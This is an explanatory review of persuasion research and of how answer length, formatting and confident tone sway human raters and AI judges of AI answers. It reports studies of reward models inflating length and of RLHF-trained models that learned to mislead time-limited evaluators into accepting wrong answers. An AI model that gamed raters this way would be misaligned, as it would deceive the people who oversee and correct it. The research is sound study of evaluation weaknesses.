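The largest replication concerned need for cognition rather than relevance. In the 1983 study by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris, students who enjoyed thinking had responded more to argument quality than those who didn't. In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) tested ten effects, including this one, at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada to see whether results depend on when in the term students take part. They consulted the original researchers where possible and published their plan in advance.

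The analysis covered 2,365 students, who read an article with strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams at their own institution. They then answered five questions about the article, and the researchers averaged the answers into a rating of argument quality.

Strong arguments did better than weak ones, by about 0.37 standard deviations. Partial eta squared was 0.033, meaning that argument quality accounted for about 3% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. In 1983, partial eta squared was 0.59, equivalent to a difference of about 2.4 standard deviations. The interaction between argument quality and need for cognition accounted for 17% of the remaining variation in 1983, but only about 0.005% in the replication, with an upper confidence limit of 0.2%. It was not significant at any of the 20 sites. FORRT records the outcome as "mixed", which is a fair description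 of the main effect but overstates the support for the interaction, the prediction that made the 1983 study important.

Several differences between the studies could have weakened the interaction. For example, the original researchers invited only students with high or low scores, while the replication included everyone. But the interaction was still absent when Ebersole and colleagues analysed only the top and bottom thirds of scorers (p = .294).

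They had also shortened the need for cognition questionnaire from 34 statements to six, to fit ten studies into half an hour. This lowered its reliability (how consistently the statements measure the same thing) from 0.87 to 0.67. A less reliable questionnaire puts more people in the wrong place on the scale, which blurs the difference between high and low scorers. By the standard formula, an interaction that explained 17% of the variation with the longer questionnaire should explain about a quarter less, or roughly 13%, with the shorter one. A study of this size would be very unlikely to miss an effect that large.

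The arguments themselves may have been the bigger problem. If readers barely noticed a difference between the strong and weak versions, need for cognition had little to magnify. Ebersole and colleagues replied that the interaction was no larger at sites where argument quality had more effect, and if anything tended to be smaller. This only partly answers the objection, because a typical site had little more than a hundred students, which made its estimates imprecise, and the average difference between the strong and weak versions was much smaller than in 1983.

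A study that measures only argument ratings could also miss a real difference in persuasion. Like Albarracin and Wyer's distracted readers, students who dislike thinking might rate arguments accurately when asked without letting those ratings affect their opinions. But that can't explain why the 1983 study found such a large interaction in its own ratings.

### The revised procedure

Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016, using earlier research to identify possible limitations of the replication. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu tested some of these in an experiment published in 2017, comparing the Many Labs 3 procedure with one revised to give the interaction a better chance of appearing. The interaction appeared only with the revised procedure.

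Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, praised Luttrell and colleagues' work as a model response to a failed replication, then repeated their experiment at nine sites with 1,219 people. With the revised procedure, argument quality again had a larger effect on people high in need for cognition (p < .001). This supported the original prediction in a large sample collected mostly by people with no stake in the theory. But the interaction was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had found, and their estimate fell outside the new study's 95% confidence interval.

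Ebersole and colleagues could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the old one (p = .135). As with Chaiken's first experiment, a significant result in one condition but not the other wouldn't establish a difference between them. A p value of .135 doesn't establish that the procedures are equally good either, because detecting a difference between two small interactions requires a very large sample.

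The interaction explained at most 0.2% of the remaining variation in the 2016 study, which used the old procedure, and at least about 0.6% in the 2017 study, which used the revised one. These ranges don't overlap, which suggests that the procedure mattered. But the students and sites also differed, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison within one study. Ebersole and colleagues recommend using the revised procedure with large samples in future work.

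### A small effect in points

The 2017 study reported the size of the interaction as f² = 0.025, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.056. This statistic compares how well a statistical model fits the data with and without the interaction:

f² = (R² with the interaction − R² without it) / (1 − R² with the interaction)

Here R² is the share of variation in people's answers that the model explains. If a model explains 20% without the interaction and about 22% with it, f² is about 0.025. Jacob Cohen's widely used rule of thumb is that 0.02 is small and 0.15 is medium.

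An extra two per cent can correspond to a noticeable difference between groups. Suppose that people rate a proposal from 1 to 9, that ratings have a standard deviation of 2 among people who are alike in the other respects, and that strong arguments produce ratings one point higher on average than weak ones. The table shows what the estimate and its limits would then imply for people one standard deviation above and below the average in need for cognition.

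| Estimate of the interaction | f² | Advantage of strong arguments, high scorers | Advantage of strong arguments, low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.006 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Best estimate | 0.025 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Upper limit | 0.056 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The best estimate is that argument quality matters about four times as much to high scorers as to low scorers. That ratio depends on the invented one-point average, but the gap of about 1.3 points between the groups doesn't. The gap could matter to someone writing for thousands of readers, but it is little help in predicting how any one reader will respond, because people with the same score who read the same message still differ by about two points in either direction.

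The 1983 results imply a much larger effect than the 2017 estimate. In 1983, the advantage of strong arguments differed by about 1.8 standard deviations between the top and bottom thirds of scorers. If scores follow a bell curve, the 2017 estimate implies a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations between the same thirds, so the real effect may be less than half as large as the original study suggested.

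A small interaction is also hard to detect. With an f² of 0.025 and participants from the whole range of scores, a study needs about 315 people for an 80% chance of a significant result. With 80 people, the chance is only about 30%. The median study in Johnson and Eagly's outcome-relevant group had 80 people, partly because Johnson and Eagly left out some experimental conditions. Those studies varied relevance, which may well have a larger effect than need for cognition. But if the effects are similar in size, many sound experiments would have missed them. The experiments that detected them would mostly have overestimated them, since a small study reaches significance only when its estimate is large. Selective publication would then have left mostly overestimates in the journals.

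### Who turns up

Researchers who get different results often suspect that their participants differed. Ebersole and colleagues examined the common belief among psychologists that students who take part early in the term are keener and give cleaner data. They found slight changes over the term in conscientiousness, mood and stress, but little evidence that these changed the results of experiments. The interaction between argument quality and need for cognition was too small for them to learn much about whether it varied over the term, so they tested the main effect of argument quality instead.

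The way researchers advertise a study may matter more. In the first of three experiments published in 2024, 243 students rated the appeal of 16 invented studies whose advertisements mentioned cash, quick course credit, fun or an interesting research question. The offers appealed differently to students motivated by rewards and students motivated by the experience itself. In the other two experiments, the wording also changed what sort of students took part, and it sometimes affected whether a replication succeeded. The three experiments had 1,009 participants in total, too few to support a much stronger claim about replication.

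The wording of a recruitment advertisement could easily affect how participants score on need for cognition. An advertisement for a challenging puzzle could attract mainly people who enjoy thinking, leaving too few low scorers for a comparison, and one offering easy course credit could do the reverse. Original papers rarely print their advertisements, so later researchers can't copy them. Recruitment is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure in 2016, though. Most university participant pools hide what a study is about until students arrive, and none of the 20 sites found the interaction, even though they recruited from very different institutions.

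### Evidence about cues

The large replications varied argument quality but no peripheral cue, so they can't show whether people who think less rely more on a speaker's expertise or fame. Johnson and Eagly averaged over such features of the speaker because too few studies had varied any one of them.

In the field experiment in *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, Dutch adults of various ages and levels of education received a message about the risks of large-scale coal power. A credible source persuaded them more than a less credible one only if they were unlikely to think about the message, judging by their involvement and need for cognition. This agrees with the razor experiment, in a more varied group of people and on a real issue. As in other studies of need for cognition, though, the groups may also have differed in education or knowledge.

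Hornikx and Hoeken's planned replications of the 1984 experiment should provide a stronger test, because they can show whether relevance makes people more sensitive to the quality of arguments and whether it makes them less impressed by their number.

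## How length and format sway people who compare AI answers

Raters who compare AI answers often have little time, nothing to gain from either answer, and perhaps no knowledge of the subject. According to the theories, these are the conditions in which cues should matter most. But raters judge the answer itself, whereas the students in the classic experiments judged a proposal that the message supported. Extra words can make an answer more useful to someone who wanted detail, even though they wouldn't make an exam a better policy. In that case, Petty and Cacioppo would count length as an argument rather than a cue.

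### What the theories predict for a rushed rater

Suppose a rater with no legal training has three minutes to compare two answers about a lease she will never sign. All three theories explain why she might favour the answer that is longer, makes more points, sounds surer and cites more sources. In the elaboration likelihood model, she is neither willing nor able to weigh the reasoning, so simple features influence her more. In the heuristic-systematic model, she applies learned rules, such as "length implies strength", and stops once she is confident enough. In the unimodel, she uses whatever evidence takes the least effort, and she can see an answer's length without reading it, while checking whether a cited case supports a claim could take an hour.

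The effect of headings is harder to predict. They may serve as a cue by making an answer look organised, or they may make the reasoning easier to follow, which should help good answers and hurt bad ones. In the unimodel, a heading can also work as a short argument, so a rushed rater may respond to its content.

The table shows what should happen if one thing about this rater changes.

| Change | Elaboration likelihood model | Heuristic-systematic model | Unimodel |
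|---|---|---|---|
| More time | Little change, since she has no reason to use it | No change if she is already confident enough | Little change, since she has no reason to do the harder reading |
| A personal stake | She tries to weigh the reasoning but can't follow it, so cues still matter | She wants more confidence, so she looks for more reliable rules and may finish unsure | She works harder, but can use only what she understands |
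| Legal knowledge | Little change, since she still doesn't care | Little change, unless she notices an error that shakes her confidence | An obvious error becomes easy evidence and counts even in a hurry |
| All three | The reasoning counts most and cues fade | The reasoning counts most, but length can still add to a good answer or tilt her reading of an ambiguous one | The most relevant information counts most, even if it is hard to use |

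The theories differ most clearly in their predictions about short, decisive flaws and about careful raters. Under the unimodel, even a hurried lawyer should reject the longer answer if it opens with the wrong deadline in bold type. Under Chaiken's model, a careful rater might still prefer the longer of two equally sound answers, while Petty and Cacioppo expect length to matter less to such a rater. None of the studies below randomly varied raters' time or stake, so they test the general prediction about cues better than these differences. They also didn't vary citations.

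### Length in thousands of ratings

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 AI models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each person's opening message, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same message and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

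| Feature of the answer | Change in rating per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the person's message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Cautious phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings. But the median answer had only 57 words, so a longer answer may well have included something useful that a shorter one left out.

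People also tended to describe their chosen answer as more "factual and informative" when it was longer. The density of numbers and names, a rough measure of factual detail, was almost unrelated to that description. In Wood and colleagues' study of environmental messages, by contrast, people who knew little were more persuaded by longer messages but did not find their arguments more valid. The two results may not conflict, because a longer answer can be more informative without being more accurate.

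People seem to have preferred longer answers partly because they wanted detail, not only because they took length as a sign of quality. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight when rating answers in others. Length also mattered more when the person's own message was long, perhaps because complicated questions need fuller answers.

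Later in each conversation, people rated pairs of answers from a single model, and longer answers still scored higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation. Differences in model quality can't explain this, but the longer answers may have been better.

How easily people notice length may also matter. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 94 people rated responses either as text or as audio. Longer responses got higher ratings in both forms, but the association was stronger for text (coefficients of 4.92 for text and 3.52 for audio; p = .045 for the difference). The unimodel could explain this, since readers see the length at once and listeners have to wait. But listeners may also be annoyed at having to hear the extra words.

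### Correcting rankings for length

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models using votes from visitors who compare two models' answers to their own questions. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes an attempt to remove the effect of style from the ranking. The usual method gives each model a strength that best predicts its wins and losses. LMSYS added terms for the difference in style between the two answers. With length alone, the formula is:

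chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + cz))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, z is the normalised difference in length between their answers, and c is the weight voters seem to give length. LMSYS measured the difference relative to the combined length of the answers, so 20 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one.

When LMSYS included length and formatting together, the weight for length was 0.249, so between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on the normalised scale would win about 56% of the time. The weights for lists, headings and bold type were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. Lists had a weight of 0.111 when LMSYS left length out, so much of their apparent appeal came from the length of the answers that contained them.

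The correction changed the model rankings considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

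These corrections can remove credit that a model earned through quality. Suppose one model writes longer answers only because it mentions exceptions that another model omits. Voters may prefer it for the exceptions, but the formula will attribute some of its wins to length and lower its score. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. A drop in the corrected ranking therefore doesn't show whether a model padded its answers or gave people more of the information they needed.

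### Making the worse answer longer

An experiment with practising lawyers comes closer to separating length from quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision, completeness and judgment. In 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-quality answer 66.9% of the time. But that answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have chosen the higher-quality one far more often.

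Yang and colleagues then had 12 of the lawyers redo 300 comparisons. The excellent answer stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one.

| Pair | Comparisons | Chose the excellent answer, original pair | Chose it after the weaker answer became longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
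| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter later hurt it:

original share = 50% + Q + L

share after the change = 50% + Q − L

L is the part of the preference associated with length, and Q is the rest. The shares of 70.3% and 43.7% give an L of 13.3 points and a Q of 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original preference was associated with length. If the two answers had been equally long, lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time. The estimate of Q is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

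This is the strongest evidence here that length can outweigh differences in quality, and it comes from people who knew the subject. That doesn't contradict the theories, under which knowledge helps only people who also have the time and motivation to use it. In the main study, the lawyers spent a median of 1.9 minutes on each comparison. In half of the pairs, one answer was at least about 600 words longer than the other, and reading 600 words alone takes more than two minutes at an ordinary pace. However, the three comparisons for each task used the same three answers, so a lawyer could read them all once and then decide quickly.

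The size of the difference in length had no clear effect on lawyers' choices in the main study. They chose the longer, better answer in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7% of those with the largest. A simple rule of favouring the longer answer would produce this result.

But the rewritten answers may have improved, because a model that has to write several hundred more words may add useful analysis as well as padding. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the two. The original difference in quality was also modest. GPT-5.4, which they used as a judge to check it, chose the excellent answer over the good one only 69 times out of 100, and it may also have been biased towards longer answers. To show that the lawyers made mistakes, someone would need to check the rewritten answers thoroughly without knowing which was which.

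### Keeping the content the same

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep their content the same. For each feature, three crowdworkers judged each of 100 pairs of answers. On average, people slightly disliked the added features (a correlation of −0.12 with their preferences).

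The features didn't all have the same effect, and people do seem to have liked lists. But given the average result, we shouldn't assume that raters reward anything that looks substantial. The example rewrites are only a sentence or two long, so it's easy to see that they have gained words without gaining much information. Something similar may have happened in Obermaier and Koch's experiments, where short, trivial arguments made a case less persuasive. Padding may be harder to notice in a two-thousand-word legal memo.

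A longer explanation can also make people more confident in an answer even though the answer is no more accurate. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, where they showed people a model's answers to trivia or exam questions, with explanations of three different lengths, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct.

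This design tests whether people think a longer explanation makes an answer more likely to be correct, and researchers can check that belief. If people were asked only which answer they preferred, they might choose the one with the longer explanation simply because they found it more helpful. Most participants knew little about the exam subjects, so they had to rely heavily on the explanation. Longer explanations may have contained more reasons as well as more words, so the experiment can't show which of the two increased confidence. Either way, people overestimated the value of the extra text as a sign of accuracy, because the experimenters had asked for longer explanations whether or not the answer was right.

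Longer answers also don't always help the people who receive them. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students showed less understanding after longer responses from an AI tutor, but more after responses with concrete elaboration. The study was observational, so the longer responses may have gone to students who were already struggling. Still, the results suggest that length is a poor measure of how much useful explanation an answer contains.

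### A confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of AI answers with hidden instructions. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another to sound cautious and uncertain. Some crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers and others marked their errors. The researchers themselves checked 300 answers for each type of error to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers had missed.

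Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also seem to have penalised cautious answers, reporting more factual errors in them than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, but the assertive tone may have raised the ratings, or people may have called answers assertive because they were good. The comparison of error counts is stronger evidence because the experimenters controlled the tone and asked directly about errors. Even so, the researchers knew what they expected to find, and all the models are now old.

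The two older theories allow for two explanations. Crowdworkers may have used the tone as a shortcut and barely checked the facts. Or they may have read carefully but given assertive claims the benefit of the doubt, as readers did with the answering-machine description when it came from *Consumer Reports*. Records of which facts the crowdworkers looked up would help distinguish between the two.

Wu and Aji (2025) also used deliberately flawed answers in *Style Over Substance*. They found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made AI judges better at assessing facts, but didn't significantly improve crowdworkers' evaluations. This suggests that crowdworkers mainly struggled to detect the errors, rather than to decide how much they should matter.

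A confident tone can also be useful. Steyvers and colleagues varied how certain a model's explanations sounded and found that people were more confident in the answers when the explanations sounded more certain. When the wording matched the model's estimate of its chance of being right, people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Persuasion by many factual claims

The largest study of AI persuasion concerns political opinions rather than ratings of answers, so it is closer to the classic experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. They rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation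 one of eight persuasion strategies.

Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under the information instruction and fewer than 10 under the others, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

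People may have changed their minds because they weighed the claims and found them convincing, or because the model seemed to know a lot. Counting the claims can't show which happened, for the same reason that Chaiken's comparison of six arguments with two couldn't. People may have thought carefully even when the claims were false, since someone who can't check a statistic may still reason well from it to the wrong conclusion.

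Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive after they adjusted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to fabricate information also didn't significantly change how much it persuaded people, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The findings suggest that errors accumulated as the models made more factual claims, and that people couldn't filter them out.

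The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims. The information instruction may also have changed the model's tone or the relevance of its claims, so the 0.3 points per claim isn't necessarily the effect of adding one claim to an otherwise identical conversation.

### Reward models and AI judges

Training can turn a slight human preference for length into a much stronger one. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues studied about 19,600 comparisons of AI answers in which people preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. A reward model trained on these comparisons gave scores that correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers used it to train another model, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). Almost all of the improvement in reward came from the extra length, and only 2% remained among answers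 of similar length.

Singhal and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding length alone. It beat the original in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the full reward model, though the AI judges may have favoured length themselves. These were small models from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current training, but they show that a reward model can exaggerate a weak pattern in human ratings. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar gap between people and a reward model, whose preferences had a correlation of +0.36 with style features that people mildly disliked.

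AI judges differ in how they respond to length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), researchers added filler to 50 answers. On a scale where zero means no preference, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to prefer the padded versions (+0.40), while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the originals (−0.12). *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that four of five reward models did better on maths problems when the correct solution was the concise one, and the fifth did much better when it was the verbose one. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges preferred the longer of two summaries about 74% of the time, although the summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average.

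AlpacaEval, a ranking based on an AI judge, corrects for length much as Chatbot Arena does. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.93 to 0.98. Since Arena's voters also favoured longer answers, this suggests that the AI judge had favoured length even more than people did. The corrected ranking may still share the voters' bias.

### Separating the cue from the content

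To find out whether raters reward length itself, researchers would need several versions of the same answer. These could be one short version and three longer ones, equal in length but different in what fills the extra space. Each rater would compare the short version with one of the longer ones, chosen at random.

| What fills the extra space | What a preference for the longer answer would suggest |
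|---|---|
| The same points in other words | Length works as a cue, unless the repetition makes the answer clearer |
| New points that are true and useful | Raters may be responding to better content, to length or to both |
| New points that are false but plausible | Raters are responding to length or to content they can't check |

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with AI agents as the audience. Repeating the conclusion until it was as long as the original reasoning persuaded the agents 70.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the reasoning itself. The result is limited to AI agents, but the same experiment could be run with people.

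Researchers would also have to vary how much time raters have and how much the judgment matters to them, because the theories' predictions depend on those conditions, not on length alone. If rushed raters prefer the repetitive answer to the short one and careful raters don't, length is acting as a cue. If both groups prefer only the answer with new, true points, the rival explanation, that longer answers win because they are better, is right. Specialists with plenty of time should first confirm which points are true, since raters' preferences can't show that.

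## Checking a long AI rationale in limited time

A rater who accepts a wrong answer has made a mistake, which isn't necessarily true of a rater who prefers a longer one. To catch an error in a rationale, a rater has to read the part that contains it, recognise that it is false and see that it matters to the answer. A time limit makes each of these steps harder.

### Three minutes for fifteen steps

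Suppose a 1,500-word rationale has fifteen steps of equal length, one of which is false. A rater who reads 250 words a minute has three minutes to judge it, so she can read 750 words, or half of the rationale. If the false step is equally likely to be anywhere, she has about a 50% chance of reaching it.

She may also read the false step without noticing anything wrong. The table compares several ways she could spend her time, using invented chances of noticing the error. "Checking" a step means spending another 30 seconds working it out for herself.

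| What she does | Minutes | Steps covered | Chance of noticing the false step if she covers it | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads at normal speed | 3 | 7.5 | 40% | 20% |
| Skims at double speed | 3 | 15 | 15% | 15% |
| Reads and checks each step | 3 | 3.3 | 80% | 18% |
| Reads everything | 6 | 15 | 40% | 40% |
| Reads and checks everything | 13.5 | 15 | 80% | 80% |

With three minutes, she misses the error at least 80% of the time, whichever method she chooses. Even when she has six minutes, enough to read every word, she misses it more than half the time.

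Some errors don't show up in any single step. For example, step 3 might give a monthly figure that step 12 treats as yearly. An invented statistic may seem fine until someone looks for its source. Checking every step also produces false alarms. If the rater wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, she will reject about 26% of flawless fifteen-step rationales.

Readers don't always start at the top. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some people said they looked first at a model's plan, and others at key assumptions or results. Several complained that the reasoning was too long. Readers who choose which steps to check could do better than the 20% in the table, but only if the errors tend to be in the steps they choose.

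### Models trained to win approval

Training a model on human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), might teach it to make the kinds of errors that raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People judged each model's answers from before and after the training, without knowing which version had written them.

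In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes. In the programming task, ten students with experience in the language had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases.

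| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | All judgments that were mistaken, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The training raised people's approval of the answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were right. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after the training.

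Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In the reading task, evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a mistaken one, and they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Further training alone doesn't seem to cause the problem either, because models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

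The study is weaker evidence about the effect of time. Each task had only one time limit, so the study doesn't show how much better the same evaluators would have done with an hour. The programming model also learned from whether its programs passed the two simplest available tests, as a stand-in for human approval. These rewards matched the students' judgments about as well as the students agreed with one another.

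### Convincing errors without a deadline

People also accept wrong explanations when they have no time limit. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table separates the claims ChatGPT got right from those it got wrong, with 16 participants in each row.

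| What participants saw with the claim | Their accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Participants spent about a minute on each claim with an explanation, whether the explanation was right or wrong. They spent two and a half minutes when they had the Wikipedia passages. Reading all ten passages would have taken more than seven minutes, so participants evidently skimmed them or read only some of them, even though they were under no time pressure.

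Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted different kinds of error in AI reasoning to see which ones people notice. Each of 800 people read one AI judgment about a moral situation, with its reasoning, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. When participants rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself, a flaw readers can find without knowing anything about the subject.

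| Reasoning | Said there was an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| A missing step | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Missing steps were the hardest to notice, and some of the 39% were probably guesses, like those that led people to object to sound reasoning. But a missing step isn't always a fault. Readers may have filled in an obvious premise themselves, as people do in conversation.

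Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. People reported errors in 50% of cases when it sounded hesitant, 47% when it was neutral and 41% when it was confident. These figures are too low to be averages over flawed reasoning alone, so they appear to include reasoning without errors. A confident tone may therefore have made people less inclined to object to anything, which would also reduce false alarms. But the drop was largest when steps were missing, so people also missed some real errors.

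People who missed an error agreed with the AI's judgment almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (4.1 and 4.2 on a seven-point scale), while those who noticed one agreed less (3.3). Noticing an error may have changed their minds, or people who disliked the judgment may have looked harder for a fault, as Edwards and Smith's students did with unwelcome arguments. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people spent much less time on an AI suggestion and its explanation when the suggestion confirmed their first choice. So a rater who already likes an answer may be the least likely to find its faults.

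Longer explanations don't make up for this. Steyvers and colleagues measured the chance that people's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 after long explanations and 0.57 after a single sentence stating the answer and how sure the model was, which is not a reliable difference. The long explanations typically had only about 60 to 120 words, so readers could easily finish them.

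*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people follow the AI more, but mostly when it was wrong, and that people's overall accuracy hardly changed. People spent the most time on the most persuasive explanations, so taking longer to read an explanation doesn't always mean reading it more critically.

### More time and higher stakes

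Both theories predict that people who are able to judge arguments do so better when they have time and motivation. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure slightly lowered accuracy and made people worse at deciding when to follow AI advice. In a pathology task described in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), average agreement with the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Both results are in the direction the theories predict, but the effects are small. The pathology advice was also an estimate, not a long argument that time pressure could keep people from finishing.

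The evidence on stakes is more mixed. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find the exit from a maze with help from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. But in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake tended to accept more wrong advice, even though they deliberated longer. In the 2024 study of performance pressure, the threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but only weakly affected whether they followed it appropriately.

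Perhaps these results differ because mazes are easy to check. Anyone who traces the path can see whether it goes through a wall, so extra effort helps. When people can't tell whether advice is right, they may spend the extra time becoming comfortable with it. Bohner's students likewise processed a message carefully only if they thought they were good at doing so.

The evidence that stakes make people more cautious with AI advice is mixed. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), advice and stakes together left people about 10.5 points less confident than their separate effects would predict. But stakes didn't reliably change how advice affected accuracy or how often people declined to answer. The result on declining matters for raters because an honest "not sure" is more useful to a developer than a confident mistake.

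None of these experiments made people justify their verdicts to someone else. Tetlock's work suggests that requiring raters to do so could help if they knew about the requirement in advance and didn't know what answer their employer hoped for.

### Making errors easier to find

Another approach is to make the rationale easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and that many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task alone. In their maze tasks, highlighting the AI's suggested path led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, but made no difference in the smallest, which people could easily solve themselves. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") didn't help with mazes of any size.

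They also tried changing the colour of the highlighted path where it went through a wall. None of the 15 people in that condition accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group is small and the method requires knowing in advance where the error is. If software could mark the false step in a legal memo, a rater wouldn't need to look for it.

Dividing a rationale into steps is more practical. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 125 students ten solutions to school maths problems, with no time limit. Some students saw ordinary text. Others saw the same reasoning as highlighted steps, lines of code or a diagram, with a summary of the problem beside it.

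| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the false step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

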